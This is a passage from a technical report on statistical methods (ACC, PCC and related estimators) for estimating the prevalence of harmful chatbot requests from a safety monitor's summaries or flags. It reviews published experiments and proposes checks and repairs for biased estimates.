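At a prevalence of 2%, R² is 0.35 for full requests and 0.13 for the flag, so a developer with only the flag needs about 2.8 times as much live traffic for the same precision. With a million live requests, the standard error is 0.024 percentage points for full requests and 0.039 for the flag. A large AI company easily has enough traffic to make up that difference. Uncertainty in the error rates matters more, since it raised the standard error to about 0.12 points in section 1.

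Prevalence estimates become far less precise when the summary or score contains almost no information about harm. In one of Tasche's examples, the test set has 100 cases, of which 20% are positive on average. The best standard deviation of the prevalence estimate is 5.7 percentage points with a score that ranks a positive case above a negative one 92% of the time, but 1,000 percentage points with a score that does so 50.3% of the time, barely better than chance.

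Developers can often recover some precision by keeping more than a yes/no flag from the classifier. Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, simulated several estimators and found that plain ACC gave the longest confidence intervals. Igiraneza and colleagues group scores into eight tiers and compare how harmful and harmless validation cases are distributed across them. Their method gave narrower intervals than other methods when the classifier was good.

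The choice of tier boundaries also matters. When Igiraneza and colleagues shifted all the scores upward in simulations, estimates got worse with tiers of equal width but not with tiers holding equal numbers of validation cases. But half of those validation cases were positive. In the running example, only 2% of requests are harmful. With eight tiers holding equal numbers of requests, the top tier would contain 12,500 requests, including every explicit and ambiguous one, so it would be cruder than the existing flag.

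### Measuring the error rates on the same input

The true-positive and false-positive rates must be measured on the monitor as it runs on live traffic, including the summarizer. Suppose a developer tests its classifier on full texts, where it flags only the explicit requests, and finds a true-positive rate of 0.40 and a false-positive rate of 0.002. In deployment the classifier reads summaries, cannot distinguish explicit from ambiguous requests, and flags 10% of traffic. With the full-text rates, ACC estimates prevalence at (0.10 − 0.002) / (0.40 − 0.002), or 24.6%, although the true figure is 2%. A new summarizing prompt, a different length limit or an updated model can cause the same mismatch.

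The validation requests must also resemble the ones the developer is counting. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest makes a daily estimate of the share of views that went to content that breaks a policy. A language model labels a sample of items, with widely viewed and risky ones more likely to be included. If the model makes more mistakes on such items, a validation set assembled for convenience will misstate its error rates. Pinterest therefore measures them on items drawn by the same sampling method. A chatbot developer could similarly label requests drawn from the monitored traffic instead of relying on a benchmark.

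### Why ACC fails under covariate shift

In the month when explicit requests tripled and ambiguous ones fell, the monitor still flagged 10% of traffic. ACC gave 2.0% and the truth was 3.4%. In the month when both kinds doubled, the monitor flagged 20%, and ACC gives:

(0.20 − 0.0847) / (0.85 − 0.0847) = 15.1%

PCC on the flag correctly estimated the true prevalence of 3.67%. Covariate shift held for the flag that month, and ACC was still wrong by a factor of four.

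*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the 2026 paper on language models as graders, derives the error that results from using one population's error rates on another. In the notation used here, its formula becomes:

error of ACC = [prevalence × change in TPR + (1 − prevalence) × change in FPR] / (old TPR − old FPR)

where TPR and FPR are again the true-positive and false-positive rates, and each change is the live rate minus the validation rate. When both kinds of request doubled, the number of harmless flagged requests rose from 8,300 to 16,600, and the false-positive rate went from 8.5% to 17.2%. ACC subtracted only the old 8.5% and treated the other false alarms as evidence of misuse. In the month with more explicit requests, the false-positive rate fell to 7.1%, so ACC subtracted too much.

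When ACC and PCC are applied to the flag, both estimates change in proportion to the change in the flagged share, but ACC always changes by 1/R² times as much as PCC, which is 7.8 times for this monitor. ACC is right if the error rates have stayed the same, in which case PCC shows about an eighth of the true change. If the posteriors given the flag have stayed the same instead, PCC is right and ACC shows nearly eight times the true change. The two methods agree only if the flagged share has not changed or the flag is a perfect classifier.

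| Case | What stays the same | Truth | CC | ACC | PCC on the flag | PCC on full requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | Everything | 2.0% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Misuse doubles, same kinds of request | What each class looks like | 4.0% | 11.5% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Misuse doubles, new requests look ordinary | What harmless requests look like | 4.0% | 9.8% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
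| Chemistry tutor launches | Full posteriors | 2.9% | 19.0% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Chemistry tutor, all new questions harmless | What harmful requests look like, nearly | 2.0% | 19.0% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Explicit requests triple, ambiguous ones fall | Full posteriors | 3.4% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Explicit and ambiguous requests double | Full posteriors and posteriors given the flag | 3.7% | 20.0% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
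| New policy counts more requests as harmful | Mix of requests | 3.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Tasche's continuous score, cut at 0.75 | Posteriors given the score | 76% | 92.5% | 128% | 56% | 76% |

ACC is accurate only on the validation set and when misuse doubles but stays the same in kind. If the tutor's new questions are all harmless, prevalence falls slightly, but the ACC estimate rises almost sevenfold. PCC on full requests is more accurate in most of these cases, but it misses half or more of the increase in misuse when its assumption fails.

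The last row is the example with normally distributed scores from section 4. With the cut at 0.75, the true-positive rate is 0.773, the false-positive rate is 0.227, and the flagged share is 0.925, so ACC returns an impossible prevalence of about 1.28 (128%). The calculation uses exact distributions, so sampling error can't be the cause. Under prior probability shift, the flagged share would be a weighted average of the two rates and would lie between them. It is higher than both, so the assumption of prior probability shift must be false here.

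A developer cannot count on such a clear warning. The flagged shares in the other examples, 19% and 20%, are well inside the permitted range of 8.5% to 85%, so the resulting estimates look possible.

### When the monitor catches some kinds of harm better than others

The prior probability shift assumption can also fail because the mix of harmful requests changes. If the monitor catches some kinds better than others, as the cluster flag rates in section 3 suggest, its overall true-positive rate changes with the mix.

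*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* measured similar differences for graders of multiple-choice exam answers. The graders saw each question and the answering model's reasoning but not its final choice, so they too worked from a reduced input. When Mistral Large graded answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, it accepted 99% of correct biology answers but only 65% of correct engineering answers. It also accepted about 60% of wrong biology answers and 20% of wrong engineering ones. Error rates measured on one mix of subjects would therefore be wrong for another.

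The error rates also depended on which model had written the answers. Mistral Large accepted only 75% of correct biology answers by another model, Gemma 3 12B. Using Qwen's error rates, ACC estimated that Gemma had answered 24% of the questions correctly, when the true figure was 77%. By the formula above, the difference in error rates accounts for about 46 points of the 52-point underestimate. ACC made Gemma look 33 points less accurate than Qwen, although Gemma was about 5 points more accurate.

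Enforcement can change the mix of harmful requests in a predictable direction. Suppose a developer suspends accounts based on flags, which removes half of the 1,700 harmful requests that the monitor catches. The 300 it misses remain, so the true-positive rate falls from 0.85 to 0.74. The true prevalence is now 1.16%, but ACC, still using the old rate, gives 0.99%, which makes the suspensions look more effective than they were. A developer that can tell the kinds of request apart could apply ACC to each kind separately (see section 8), but a summary may hide that distinction too.

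### Very rare categories

At low prevalence, a tiny mistake in the false-positive rate can ruin the correction. Suppose that 0.01% of requests are harmful, the true-positive rate is 0.9 and the false-positive rate is 0.1%. The monitor flags 0.109% of traffic, and all but 0.009 percentage points of that are false alarms. With the correct rates, ACC recovers 0.01%. The other rows show what happens when the developer has one of the rates wrong:

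| Assumed true-positive rate | Assumed false-positive rate | ACC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10% | 0.010% |
| 0.9 | 0.12% | −0.012% |
| 0.9 | 0.08% | 0.032% |
| 0.7 | 0.10% | 0.013% |

An error of 0.02 percentage points in the false-positive rate either triples the estimate or makes it negative, depending on its direction. As in section 1, a much larger error in the true-positive rate barely changes the estimate. For this reason, *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), which studies bias in prevalence models, treats the true-positive rate as known in its simulations.

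Errors of 0.02 percentage points in the false-positive rate are hard to avoid. If the developer labels 25,000 harmless requests, it can expect about 25 false alarms, give or take 5, so the standard error is 0.02 points. To estimate the prevalence with a standard error of a tenth of its value, it would need about 12 million labelled harmless requests. Even with that many labels, if the live false-positive rate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% with no change in misuse, ACC's estimate of misuse would triple.

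For the same reason, Pinterest tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives, as Dobi and colleagues explain. It publishes the uncorrected share internally and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when certain triggers are met, such as the false-positive rate reaching about a tenth of that share.

At that threshold the correction is still fairly safe, because misjudging the false-positive rate by a fifth changes the estimate by only about 2%. The correction becomes less reliable as the raw count needs more correcting. In the example above, the false-positive rate is 92% of the flagged share, and the same relative error changes the estimate by more than 200%.

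Replacing negative estimates with zero also biases the average upward. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this whenever the flagged share is below the grader's false-positive rate of 3.2%, which is estimated from 3 mistakes in 94 pairs. In the example here, estimates of −0.012% and 0.032% average to the correct 0.010%, but replacing the negative one with zero raises the average to 0.016%. The developer should therefore keep negative values when combining months, even if it would not publish them individually.

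### A monitor that never raises a flag

ACC has nothing to correct if the monitor flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies a production AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model judges each test conversation, and an automated gate gives a separate pass-or-fail verdict. The gate passed every conversation in a batch of 100, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects.

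With no flags, ACC's numerator is zero minus the false-positive rate, so the estimate is zero or negative whatever the true-positive rate. If the gate never flags anything, both rates are zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Such a gate satisfies the prior probability shift assumption, since its output is always the same for both classes, but it carries no information about prevalence.

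The judge had detected many of the problems, writing a note about a suspected bug in 125 of the 220 conversations in one corpus. The gate failed none of these conversations either, because it responds only to crashes, missing replies and certain fixed checks. It does not use the judge's scores or notes, so the information was lost after the classifier had produced it. A developer in this position could treat the notes as flags and measure their error rates, which would at least provide the inputs ACC needs.

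Zhang and colleagues also apply the correction to a hypothetical gate that did raise flags. In an earlier batch the gate had caught 2 of 9 recurring problems (22%), and the catch rate pooled over batches was about 18%. If a gate with a true-positive rate in this range failed 10% of conversations, the true share of bad conversations would be between 29% and 56%, depending on the assumed false-positive rate. They present this only as a rough illustration because nobody had measured the false-positive rate and the 18% to 22% range is for recurring problems, not conversations.

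That difference in units can change the estimate considerably. Suppose the two problems that the gate caught accounted for 80% of bad conversations, and the gate failed all of those conversations. Its true-positive rate for conversations would be 0.80. With no false alarms, a failure rate of 10% would then imply that 12.5% of conversations were bad. Using 0.20 as the true-positive rate would instead give 50%.

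The test set also deliberately included many situations in which the agent had to keep track of several turns, such as a customer asking for a total, asking two questions about caffeine and then confirming the order. The judge was worst at problems of this kind. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect the gate to catch a larger share of problems in ordinary traffic than in the test, which would make a correction based on the test set too large.

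Safety teams can also make the opposite mistake of applying an account-level true-positive rate to requests. A monitor might catch 90% of abusive accounts but flag only 10% of harmful requests, because each account sends many requests and needs only one flag to be caught. If the developer used 0.9 as the true-positive rate for requests, ACC would estimate the prevalence of harmful requests at a ninth of its true value, even with no false alarms.

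## What do experiments show about the size of the errors?

In published tests, estimators were typically off by 1 to 5 percentage points when their assumptions held. When their assumptions failed, the errors ranged from a few points to 65. The tests used product reviews, exam answers and simulated scores, in which the class being measured was usually far more common than harmful requests are. None compared estimates from full texts with estimates from summaries of the same texts.

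For a long time, researchers tested estimators almost entirely under prior probability shift. In the standard procedure, introduced by Forman in 2005, they randomly remove positive or negative items from a labelled set until it has the desired prevalence. Random removal leaves the appearance of each class unchanged, so these tests suit ACC by design. Apart from Tasche's theoretical work, González and colleagues could name only one earlier paper on estimating prevalence that dealt with covariate shift, *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations* by Card and Smith (2018). Later papers cite it for the point that averaging a classifier's probabilities gives an accurate prevalence estimate if those probabilities are calibrated for the new data.

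Meeting that condition is as hard as solving the original problem. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proved that if a method could perfectly calibrate a classifier on unlabelled data, averaging the calibrated scores would give the prevalence. Conversely, a perfect prevalence estimator could calibrate any score by estimating the prevalence among the items that share each value.

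### Changing only the prevalence

González and colleagues compared six estimators on Amazon reviews of books and electronics, counting four or five stars as positive and one or two as negative. They trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, on 5,000 reviews. Each estimator used the classifier's output to estimate the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. They measured error as the average distance between the estimated and true shares (the mean absolute error).

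Besides CC, ACC and PCC, they tested three methods that assume prior probability shift. PACC applies the ACC correction to the average probability instead of the share of items flagged. DyS finds the mix of positive and negative validation items whose scores best fit the scores in the new data. SLD averages the posteriors to estimate prevalence, updates the posteriors to match that estimate, and repeats until the values stop changing.

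When the prevalence differed by 50 points between training and test data, SLD was off by 2 to 3 points, PACC by about 4, ACC by about 9, and CC and PCC by 16 or 17. A few very large errors raised ACC's average. They occurred when one class made up only 2% of the training reviews, which left too few examples to measure the error rates well. In 46 of the 100 worst cases, the estimated true-positive and false-positive rates differed by less than 0.05. Without these very large errors, ACC would have done about as well as PACC. Validation data for a rare kind of misuse have the same imbalance unless the developer deliberately adds harmful examples.

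In these tests PCC was off by 11 points even when the prevalence had not changed, probably because the tuning procedure could make the classifier treat both classes as equally common. Another part of the study gives a cleaner measure of PCC's error, because both sets had the same mix of books and electronics. There PCC was off by about 10 points when the prevalence changed by 25 points, and by 19 or 20 when it changed by 50. Its estimate moved by about 60% of the true change each time, as Tasche's formula in section 2 predicts for an R² of 0.6. The flag in the running example has an R² of only 0.13.

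Moreo repeated this kind of test on ten datasets of numerical records with four types of classifier, varying the test prevalence from 0 to 100%. KDEy, a relative of DyS that uses smooth curves instead of histograms, did best, and PACC came second. On the dataset most like a safety monitor's, where 2.1% of items were positive, CC was off by 22 to 35 percentage points depending on the classifier, while PACC was off by 3 or 4 points with three of the four classifiers.

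That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that PACC can measure a prevalence of 2%. Positive items were rare in the training data but made up half of the test items on average. An error of 3 points would be larger than the share of harmful requests in the running example, and 60 times the share in a category that makes up 0.05% of messages. A developer's larger samples would reduce only the random part of that error.

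### Changing the mix of topics

González and colleagues also varied the proportions of book and electronics reviews. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points for a classifier trained on data in which half the reviews were positive.

| Training and test reviews | Test prevalence | CC | ACC | PCC | SLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix in both | 50% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Trained on books, tested on electronics | 50% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 11.5 |
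| Trained on electronics, tested on books | 50% | 10.7 | 14.7 | 6.5 | 20.0 |
| Same mix in both | 75% | 6.8 | 1.9 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| Trained on books, tested on electronics | 75% | 6.6 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 8.6 |
| Trained on electronics, tested on books | 75% | 23.1 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 23.6 |

PCC has the smallest error in the first three rows, as the theory predicts for covariate shift. But the prevalence in those rows is 50% in both the training and the test data, so repeating the training prevalence would have given no error. This favors PCC, because its estimates tend to stay close to the training prevalence.

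Within each product category, the last three rows test prior probability shift, not covariate shift as section 2 defined it, although the study classifies the changes in both topic and prevalence as "global mixed covariate shift". To raise the prevalence to 75%, the experimenters drew more positive reviews within each category. This triples the odds that any given review is positive, so the posteriors change. González and colleagues conclude that PCC is suitable only when the prevalence is not expected to change much. Their results support this for changes that come from selecting items by label, but not for covariate shift in general, because a change in the mix of inputs can change the prevalence without changing any posterior, as happened when the chemistry tutor launched.

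The experimenters could also have used the reviews to test that case. Excluding three-star reviews, about 82% of book reviews and 70% of electronics reviews in the original data were positive. If the experimenters had kept these shares, replacing electronics reviews with book reviews would have raised the prevalence by 12 percentage points without changing the posteriors within either category.

Moreo's covariate shift experiments have the same limitation. They used film reviews from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp. For each pair of sites, Moreo trained three language models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) as classifiers on reviews from the first site. He then tested each on 100 samples of 250 reviews, with the mix shifting gradually from the first site to the second. PCC and plain CC both beat PACC, SLD and KDEy. TransCal, a method for calibrating classifiers under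 covariate shift, did best overall when Moreo averaged its calibrated probabilities to estimate prevalence.

The datasets from all three sites were half positive, so always answering 50% would have been off by only about 2.5 points on average, due to chance variation in samples of 250. When Moreo varied the prevalence instead, TransCal came last, with average errors of about 15 to 24 points, while always answering 50% would have been off by 25. So TransCal may have done best under covariate shift largely because its estimates stay near 50% whatever the data. Moreo noticed that the ranking of methods nearly reversed between the two kinds of shift and concluded that choosing a method requires knowing which kind has occurred.

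A third experiment by González and colleagues is more like an abuse campaign, because only one cluster of positive items grew or shrank. They kept the numbers of negative reviews and positive electronics reviews fixed and added or removed positive book reviews, so that the prevalence ranged from 25% to 75%. ACC, PACC, DyS and SLD all did worse than when both kinds of positive review changed together. CC and PCC did better, but only by accident. When positive book reviews were removed, the remaining positive reviews were mostly of a kind the classifier often missed, and these misses partly offset the two methods' tendency to overestimate a falling prevalence.

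The study calls this local covariate shift, but the posteriors changed here as well. Two thirds of the book reviews in the training data were positive, compared with none in the test samples at 25% prevalence and almost 90% in those at 75%. A developer whose monitor catches an old kind of abuse better than a new one could get estimates that are too high or too low, and might think an estimator is accurate when two errors have cancelled out.

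The experimenters also changed the number of stars that counted as positive, much as a developer might rewrite its policy. Every estimator got worse as the training and test definitions moved apart, because unlabelled data doesn't reveal a new definition. But when prevalence was 50% in training and 75% in the test data, some changes of definition happened to reduce PCC's error, because they made the classifier's scores too high and so offset PCC's underestimate.

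### What the experimenter changes and what the classifier reads

In these studies, "covariate shift" means that the experimenter changes one property of the data while the estimator works from different information. González and colleagues changed the share of reviews in each product category, but their classifier received a list of word weights for each review, not its category. The list discards word order and omits any word that appeared fewer than three times in the training data. The estimators received even less information, only the classifier's probability or its yes/no verdict. In Moreo's experiments, a language model turned each review into numbers, and the estimators again worked from the classifier's output.

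Each step is a reduction of the kind that section 4 described, so the posteriors can change for the scores even if they stay the same for the full reviews. For example, "predictable" is probably a complaint in a review of a thriller and praise in a review of a keyboard. If the rest of a short review doesn't reveal the product, the chance that the review is positive depends on the mix of books and electronics, even though nothing has changed within either category.

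This makes PCC's errors of 5.5 and 6.5 points hard to interpret. Some of the error may come from information that the word weights and scores discard. Some must come from unfamiliar vocabulary, since a classifier trained only on book reviews has learned little about words such as "battery". The experiment cannot separate these causes because it has no version that gives the estimator the full review and its category. A large PCC error in such a test is therefore not evidence that covariate shift failed for the full texts, and a small error is not evidence that it held for the scores, especially when the prevalence did not change.

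Moreo considered whether the experiments had produced covariate shift, and pointed out that errors grew as more reviews came from the second site. This confirms that the data changed in a way that affects the classifiers, but it doesn't show that a given text was equally likely to be positive on both sites, which covariate shift also requires.

Star ratings also arise differently from policy labels. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* uses product reviews to illustrate both causal directions from section 2. A reviewer's own opinion comes before the text, like harm defined by intent, whereas other people's judgement of whether the review is helpful depends on the text, like harm defined by a written policy. The star ratings in these experiments record the reviewer's own opinion, so the experiments may make covariate shift look less plausible than it is for a developer with a fixed policy and full requests.

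### Strong and weak classifiers

The size of the error from a wrong assumption depends heavily on how well the classifier separates the classes. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* tested this with simulated scores for 20,000 items before the shift, up to 2,000 of them labeled, and 20,000 after it. It compared PCC with a *mixture model*, which, like DyS, finds the mix of the two classes that best fits the new scores and so relies on the same assumption as ACC.

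| Classifier | What stays the same | Old prevalence | New prevalence | Mixture model | PCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Scores within each class | 20.0% | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Weak | Scores within each class | 20.0% | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Strong | Posterior given the score | 23.1% | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Weak | Posterior given the score | 31.2% | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

When the method's assumption was right, even the weak classifier gave a nearly correct estimate. When it was wrong, the error was 3 to 7 points with the strong classifier and 36 or 65 points with the weak one. In the second row, the PCC estimate rose only about a tenth as much as the actual prevalence. In the last row, the prevalence hardly changed, but the scores rose, so the mixture model estimated that nearly every item was positive.

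The confidence intervals did not reflect the size of the errors. In the second row, PCC's 95% interval was 22.6% to 25.7%, while the true figure was 60%. The interval accounted for random error in the labelled sample but was calculated as if the assumption held.

A summary that drops information about harm makes a monitor weaker. This evidence suggests that a weaker monitor increases the error mainly when the assumption is wrong, because it makes the estimate more sensitive to the choice between ACC and PCC. PCC on a crude input also has a limited range, because it averages the posteriors and so cannot go above the highest or below the lowest. In the running example, the PCC estimate from the flag can never exceed 17%, even if every request is harmful.

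The third row is the only result so far in which the prevalence changed substantially and PCC's assumption held. But the simulation directly held the posterior for each score constant, and it had no full texts. It therefore shows what happens if covariate shift holds for a score, but not how often a shift in real texts leaves a score's posteriors unchanged.

### Toxic comments on three platforms

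*Calibrate-Extrapolate* also applied both assumptions to real comments on news stories. The classifier was Jigsaw's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. Crowdworkers labelled about 1,150 comments from August 2021 on each of three platforms, with five people judging each one. The paper then estimated the toxic share of comments in each week of 2022. Its main estimates were 12.9% for YouTube, 9.4% for Twitter/X and 7.8% for Reddit.

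The choice of assumption affected these estimates much more than sampling error did. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter/X appeared less toxic than Reddit if toxic and non-toxic posts each had the same distribution of scores as before, but more toxic if posts with a given score were as likely to be toxic as before. A developer could face the same problem when comparing misuse of two products.

The labels also showed that a YouTube comment with a score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a comment with the same score on the other platforms. So if a developer learned one set of posteriors from all its products together, a change in each product's share of traffic could make the estimate wrong.

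In May 2022 the API began giving many comments much lower scores, which in effect replaced one classifier with another. The paper fitted a new calibration curve to the old labelled comments. The estimates that assumed stable classes still fell sharply that month, while PCC's estimates hardly changed. A sudden and lasting drop in toxicity on all three platforms is unlikely, so the paper takes PCC's steadiness as one reason to prefer its assumption here. The sharp fall is good evidence against assuming stable classes, but PCC's steadiness is weaker evidence for PCC, which tends to respond little to any change. Nobody labelled comments from 2022, so the study cannot establish how large either method's error was.

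### Reusing one set of error rates

The example of reused error rates in Section 6 comes from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the May 2026 study of language models as judges. The full study covers four subjects from the MMLU-Pro exam and two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, and an answer key gives the true figures.

The experiment used a third of the questions to measure error rates and the rest to test the estimates. The table gives Gemma 3 12B's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5 7B's, in percentage points. "Shared" means ACC applied the error rates from Qwen's answers to both models, and "separate" means it used each model's own.

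| Subject | Judge | True gap | Uncorrected | ACC, shared | ACC, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 |
| Math | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 |
| Law | Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | −5.6 |
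| Engineering | Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +2.3 |

In all eight comparisons, ACC with shared error rates gave estimates further from the truth than the uncorrected verdicts did. In five of them, it put the wrong model ahead. For math and biology, its 95% confidence intervals excluded zero under both judges, so the wrong answer also looked statistically significant.

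The formula explains why. When both estimates use the same two error rates, the false-positive rate cancels out of the difference:

estimated gap = difference in accepted shares / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The correction can therefore only enlarge the uncorrected gap, not reverse it. If the judge is more lenient towards one model, ACC enlarges the effect of that leniency too. The same applies when a developer compares two months using one set of error rates. For the monitor in the running example, ACC multiplies the change in the flagged share by 1.31. For Mistral Large on law, where the two rates differ by only 0.18, the multiplier is more than 5.

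In the math results, the gap between each judge's true-positive and false-positive rates did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between Qwen's answers and Gemma's. Yet with Mistral Large as the judge, using the same error rates for both models gave Qwen an apparent 9-point lead when the two were practically equal. Small differences in error rates can therefore matter, and failing to detect them in a small calibration set does not prove that the rates are equal.

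Using separate error rates gave a closer estimate in seven of the eight comparisons, but the estimates were often very imprecise. For biology with Mistral Large, the confidence interval ran from −64 to +53 points, which at least shows how little we can learn from the judge.

A company that monitors a chatbot's replies faces a new population of this kind with each new model, and a company that monitors requests faces one with each new product, country or group of users. The size of the errors measured here does not apply to harmful requests, because the models answered between about 30% and 77% of the questions correctly and harmful requests are much rarer than that.

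The study also does not show how much of the error comes from the reduced input. The judges never saw the final answer letter, although the remaining text could have revealed the answer. To measure how removing the letter affected the error, the experimenter would have to run the judges again with the letter included.

### An experiment that varies the monitor's input

None of these studies changes what the monitor reads while keeping the items and their labels the same. The closest is the test in section 3, where Williams and colleagues hid the model's reasoning from the graders, but it concerned bad replies and did not compare summaries, tiers and flags. None of this work measures how much error summarizing real requests causes in the prevalence estimate.

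A developer with access to its own requests could measure the size of the errors directly. People would first label a large set of full requests under a fixed policy. The developer would then store each request in four forms: the full text, the summary its monitor normally produces, the harm tier and the flag. All four forms would keep the label given to the full request.

The developer would set aside part of this collection as validation data and build many artificial months of live traffic from the rest. To simulate covariate shift, it would vary the mix of topics, languages or other text features without using the labels, so the posterior for each full request would stay the same. The summaries should preserve some of these features and omit others. The features must also be related to harm so that prevalence changes from month to month. Otherwise an estimator could have the smallest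 error just by repeating the old figure, as in the review experiments. A second series of months, selected by label, would test prior probability shift.

For each of the four forms, the developer would learn the posteriors and error rates on the validation data, apply PCC and ACC to every artificial month, and compare the results with the labelled count. The baseline would be a constant guess equal to the validation prevalence. Subtracting the error on full texts from the error on summaries in the same month would give the error added by summarizing.

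The full-text classifier also needs checking, since it too reduces a request to a score. The developer chose how much more common to make each topic, so it knows the importance weights. Weighting the validation labels by them gives an estimate that needs no classifier and is correct apart from sampling error. If the PCC estimate from full texts differs from this one by more than sampling error, the classifier's score leaves out relevant information or its probabilities are wrong.

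The covariance formula in section 4 predicts the size of PCC's error for each feature that the summaries omit. The experiment would therefore test the theory as well as measure the error for one company's summaries.

The main obstacle is the number of labels needed. At a prevalence of 0.1%, an artificial month of 100,000 requests contains about 100 harmful ones, and that number would typically vary by about 10 by chance. The developer could begin with a more common category. If 5% of requests belong to it, 2,000 requests contain about 100 cases.

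## Can the failure be detected or repaired?

A developer can often detect the failure without new labels if it still has the full text of a sample of live requests. If it has only the summaries, it can bound the prevalence but can't tell where the true value falls within those bounds. Labelling a few thousand live requests removes the need for either shift assumption, although very rare categories remain hard to measure.

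### Checks that need no new labels

PCC on summaries fails when the mix of requests behind a summary changes, so the most direct check is to compare that mix in the validation data with the mix in live traffic. Tasche calls it *conditional distribution invariance* when the mix has not changed. If this invariance holds for a summary, and covariate shift holds for full requests, then the posterior given the summary is also unchanged, and PCC on the summary is correct for that month.

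This check would have found the problem quickly in the month when explicit requests tripled. About 10% of flagged validation requests are explicit, so if the mix had not changed, a random sample of 500 flagged live requests would contain about 50 explicit ones, give or take 7. That month, it would have contained about 150. A program can do the counting, and nobody has to decide which requests are harmful.

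The check can fail even when the estimate is right, because the mix of requests can change in ways unrelated to harm, like the rise in French traffic in section 4. It also covers only the features that the developer compared, so it would miss a change in the intent behind identical texts. A developer that deleted the live requests and kept only the flags can't run the check.

Importance weights give a more specific test because they show whether the change in the mix is related to harm. To estimate them, the developer can pool equal numbers of validation and live requests and train a classifier to tell which set each request came from. In the example, an explicit request in this pool has a 75% chance of being live, so its weight is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The developer can then check the condition from section 5, that harmful and harmless validation requests with the same summary have the same average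 weight. Flagged harmful requests have an average weight of 1.82 and flagged harmless ones 0.83, so the condition does not hold. Tasche warns that the weights may be no easier to estimate than the posteriors for full requests.

Section 2 compared ACC estimates from two monitors. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* suggests also comparing PCC-type estimates from two independent classifiers. If one kind of estimator gives similar estimates with both classifiers, its assumption is the more reasonable one. The table shows this comparison for the same two monitors, the second of which flags only explicit requests.

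| Month | Estimator | Original monitor | Explicit-only monitor | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit requests triple, ambiguous ones fall | ACC | 2.0% | 7.0% | 3.4% |
| Explicit requests triple, ambiguous ones fall | PCC | 2.0% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Misuse doubles, same kinds of request | ACC | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Misuse doubles, same kinds of request | PCC | 2.3% | 2.6% | 4.0% |

The check works in both months, but the gap between estimates can be small even when both are wrong. In the last row, the two PCC estimates differ by only 0.3 percentage points, and both are far too low. PCC estimates tend to stay near the old prevalence, so they are often close to each other whether or not they are right. The developer should compare the gap between two estimates with their sampling error, which is much smaller than 0.3 points for a million live requests and a large validation set.

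Comparing ACC and PCC on a single flag is a much weaker check. When explicit requests tripled, both gave the same wrong estimate, 2.0%. Their agreement is evidence only that the flagged share has not changed. Likewise, two classifiers that read the same summaries cannot detect a change in something the summaries omit. The second monitor in the table helps only because it can tell explicit requests from ambiguous ones.

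### Going back to the full requests

The simplest repair is to apply PCC to full requests, or to a score detailed enough to separate requests of different risk. This repair assumes that covariate shift holds for the full requests, that the posteriors are accurate and that the validation data contain every kind of live request. In the example, a summary with three values instead of two would give the correct 3.4%.

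One reason for using summaries is the cost of running a language model over all traffic (Section 3), but a prevalence estimate needs only a random sample. If the developer applied PCC to 20,000 randomly sampled full requests, the standard error would be only about 0.1 percentage points. The developer could use this sample to estimate the prevalence and keep the cheap monitor for finding abusers.

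The importance-weighted labels from section 2 are an alternative that needs no posteriors. In the example, they give 800 × 3 + 900 × 7/9 + 300 × 1 = 3,400 harmful requests per 100,000, or 3.4%. This method relies on the same assumption as PCC, and its weights must also be computed from full requests. If they were computed from the flags, they would all equal 1, because flags were as common as before, and the estimate would be 2.0%.

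Tasche proposes a third method, *probing*, which replaces the posteriors with many yes/no classifiers. Each classifier has a threshold t between 0 and 1. A missed harmful request costs 1 − t and a false alarm costs t, so the cheapest policy is to flag a request when its posterior is above t. An explicit request, with a posterior of 0.80, is therefore worth flagging at 80% of all thresholds, and an ambiguous one at 10%. The algorithm has six steps:

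1. Choose a closely spaced set of thresholds between 0 and 1.
2. For each threshold, train a classifier on the validation data to make the total cost as low as possible.
3. Give each request a score equal to the share of thresholds at which it gets a flag, counting each threshold by its distance from the one below.
4. For each threshold, test whether flagging the requests with scores above it would cost less than using the classifier from step 2. If so, replace that classifier with this rule.
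5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no replacement lowers the cost.
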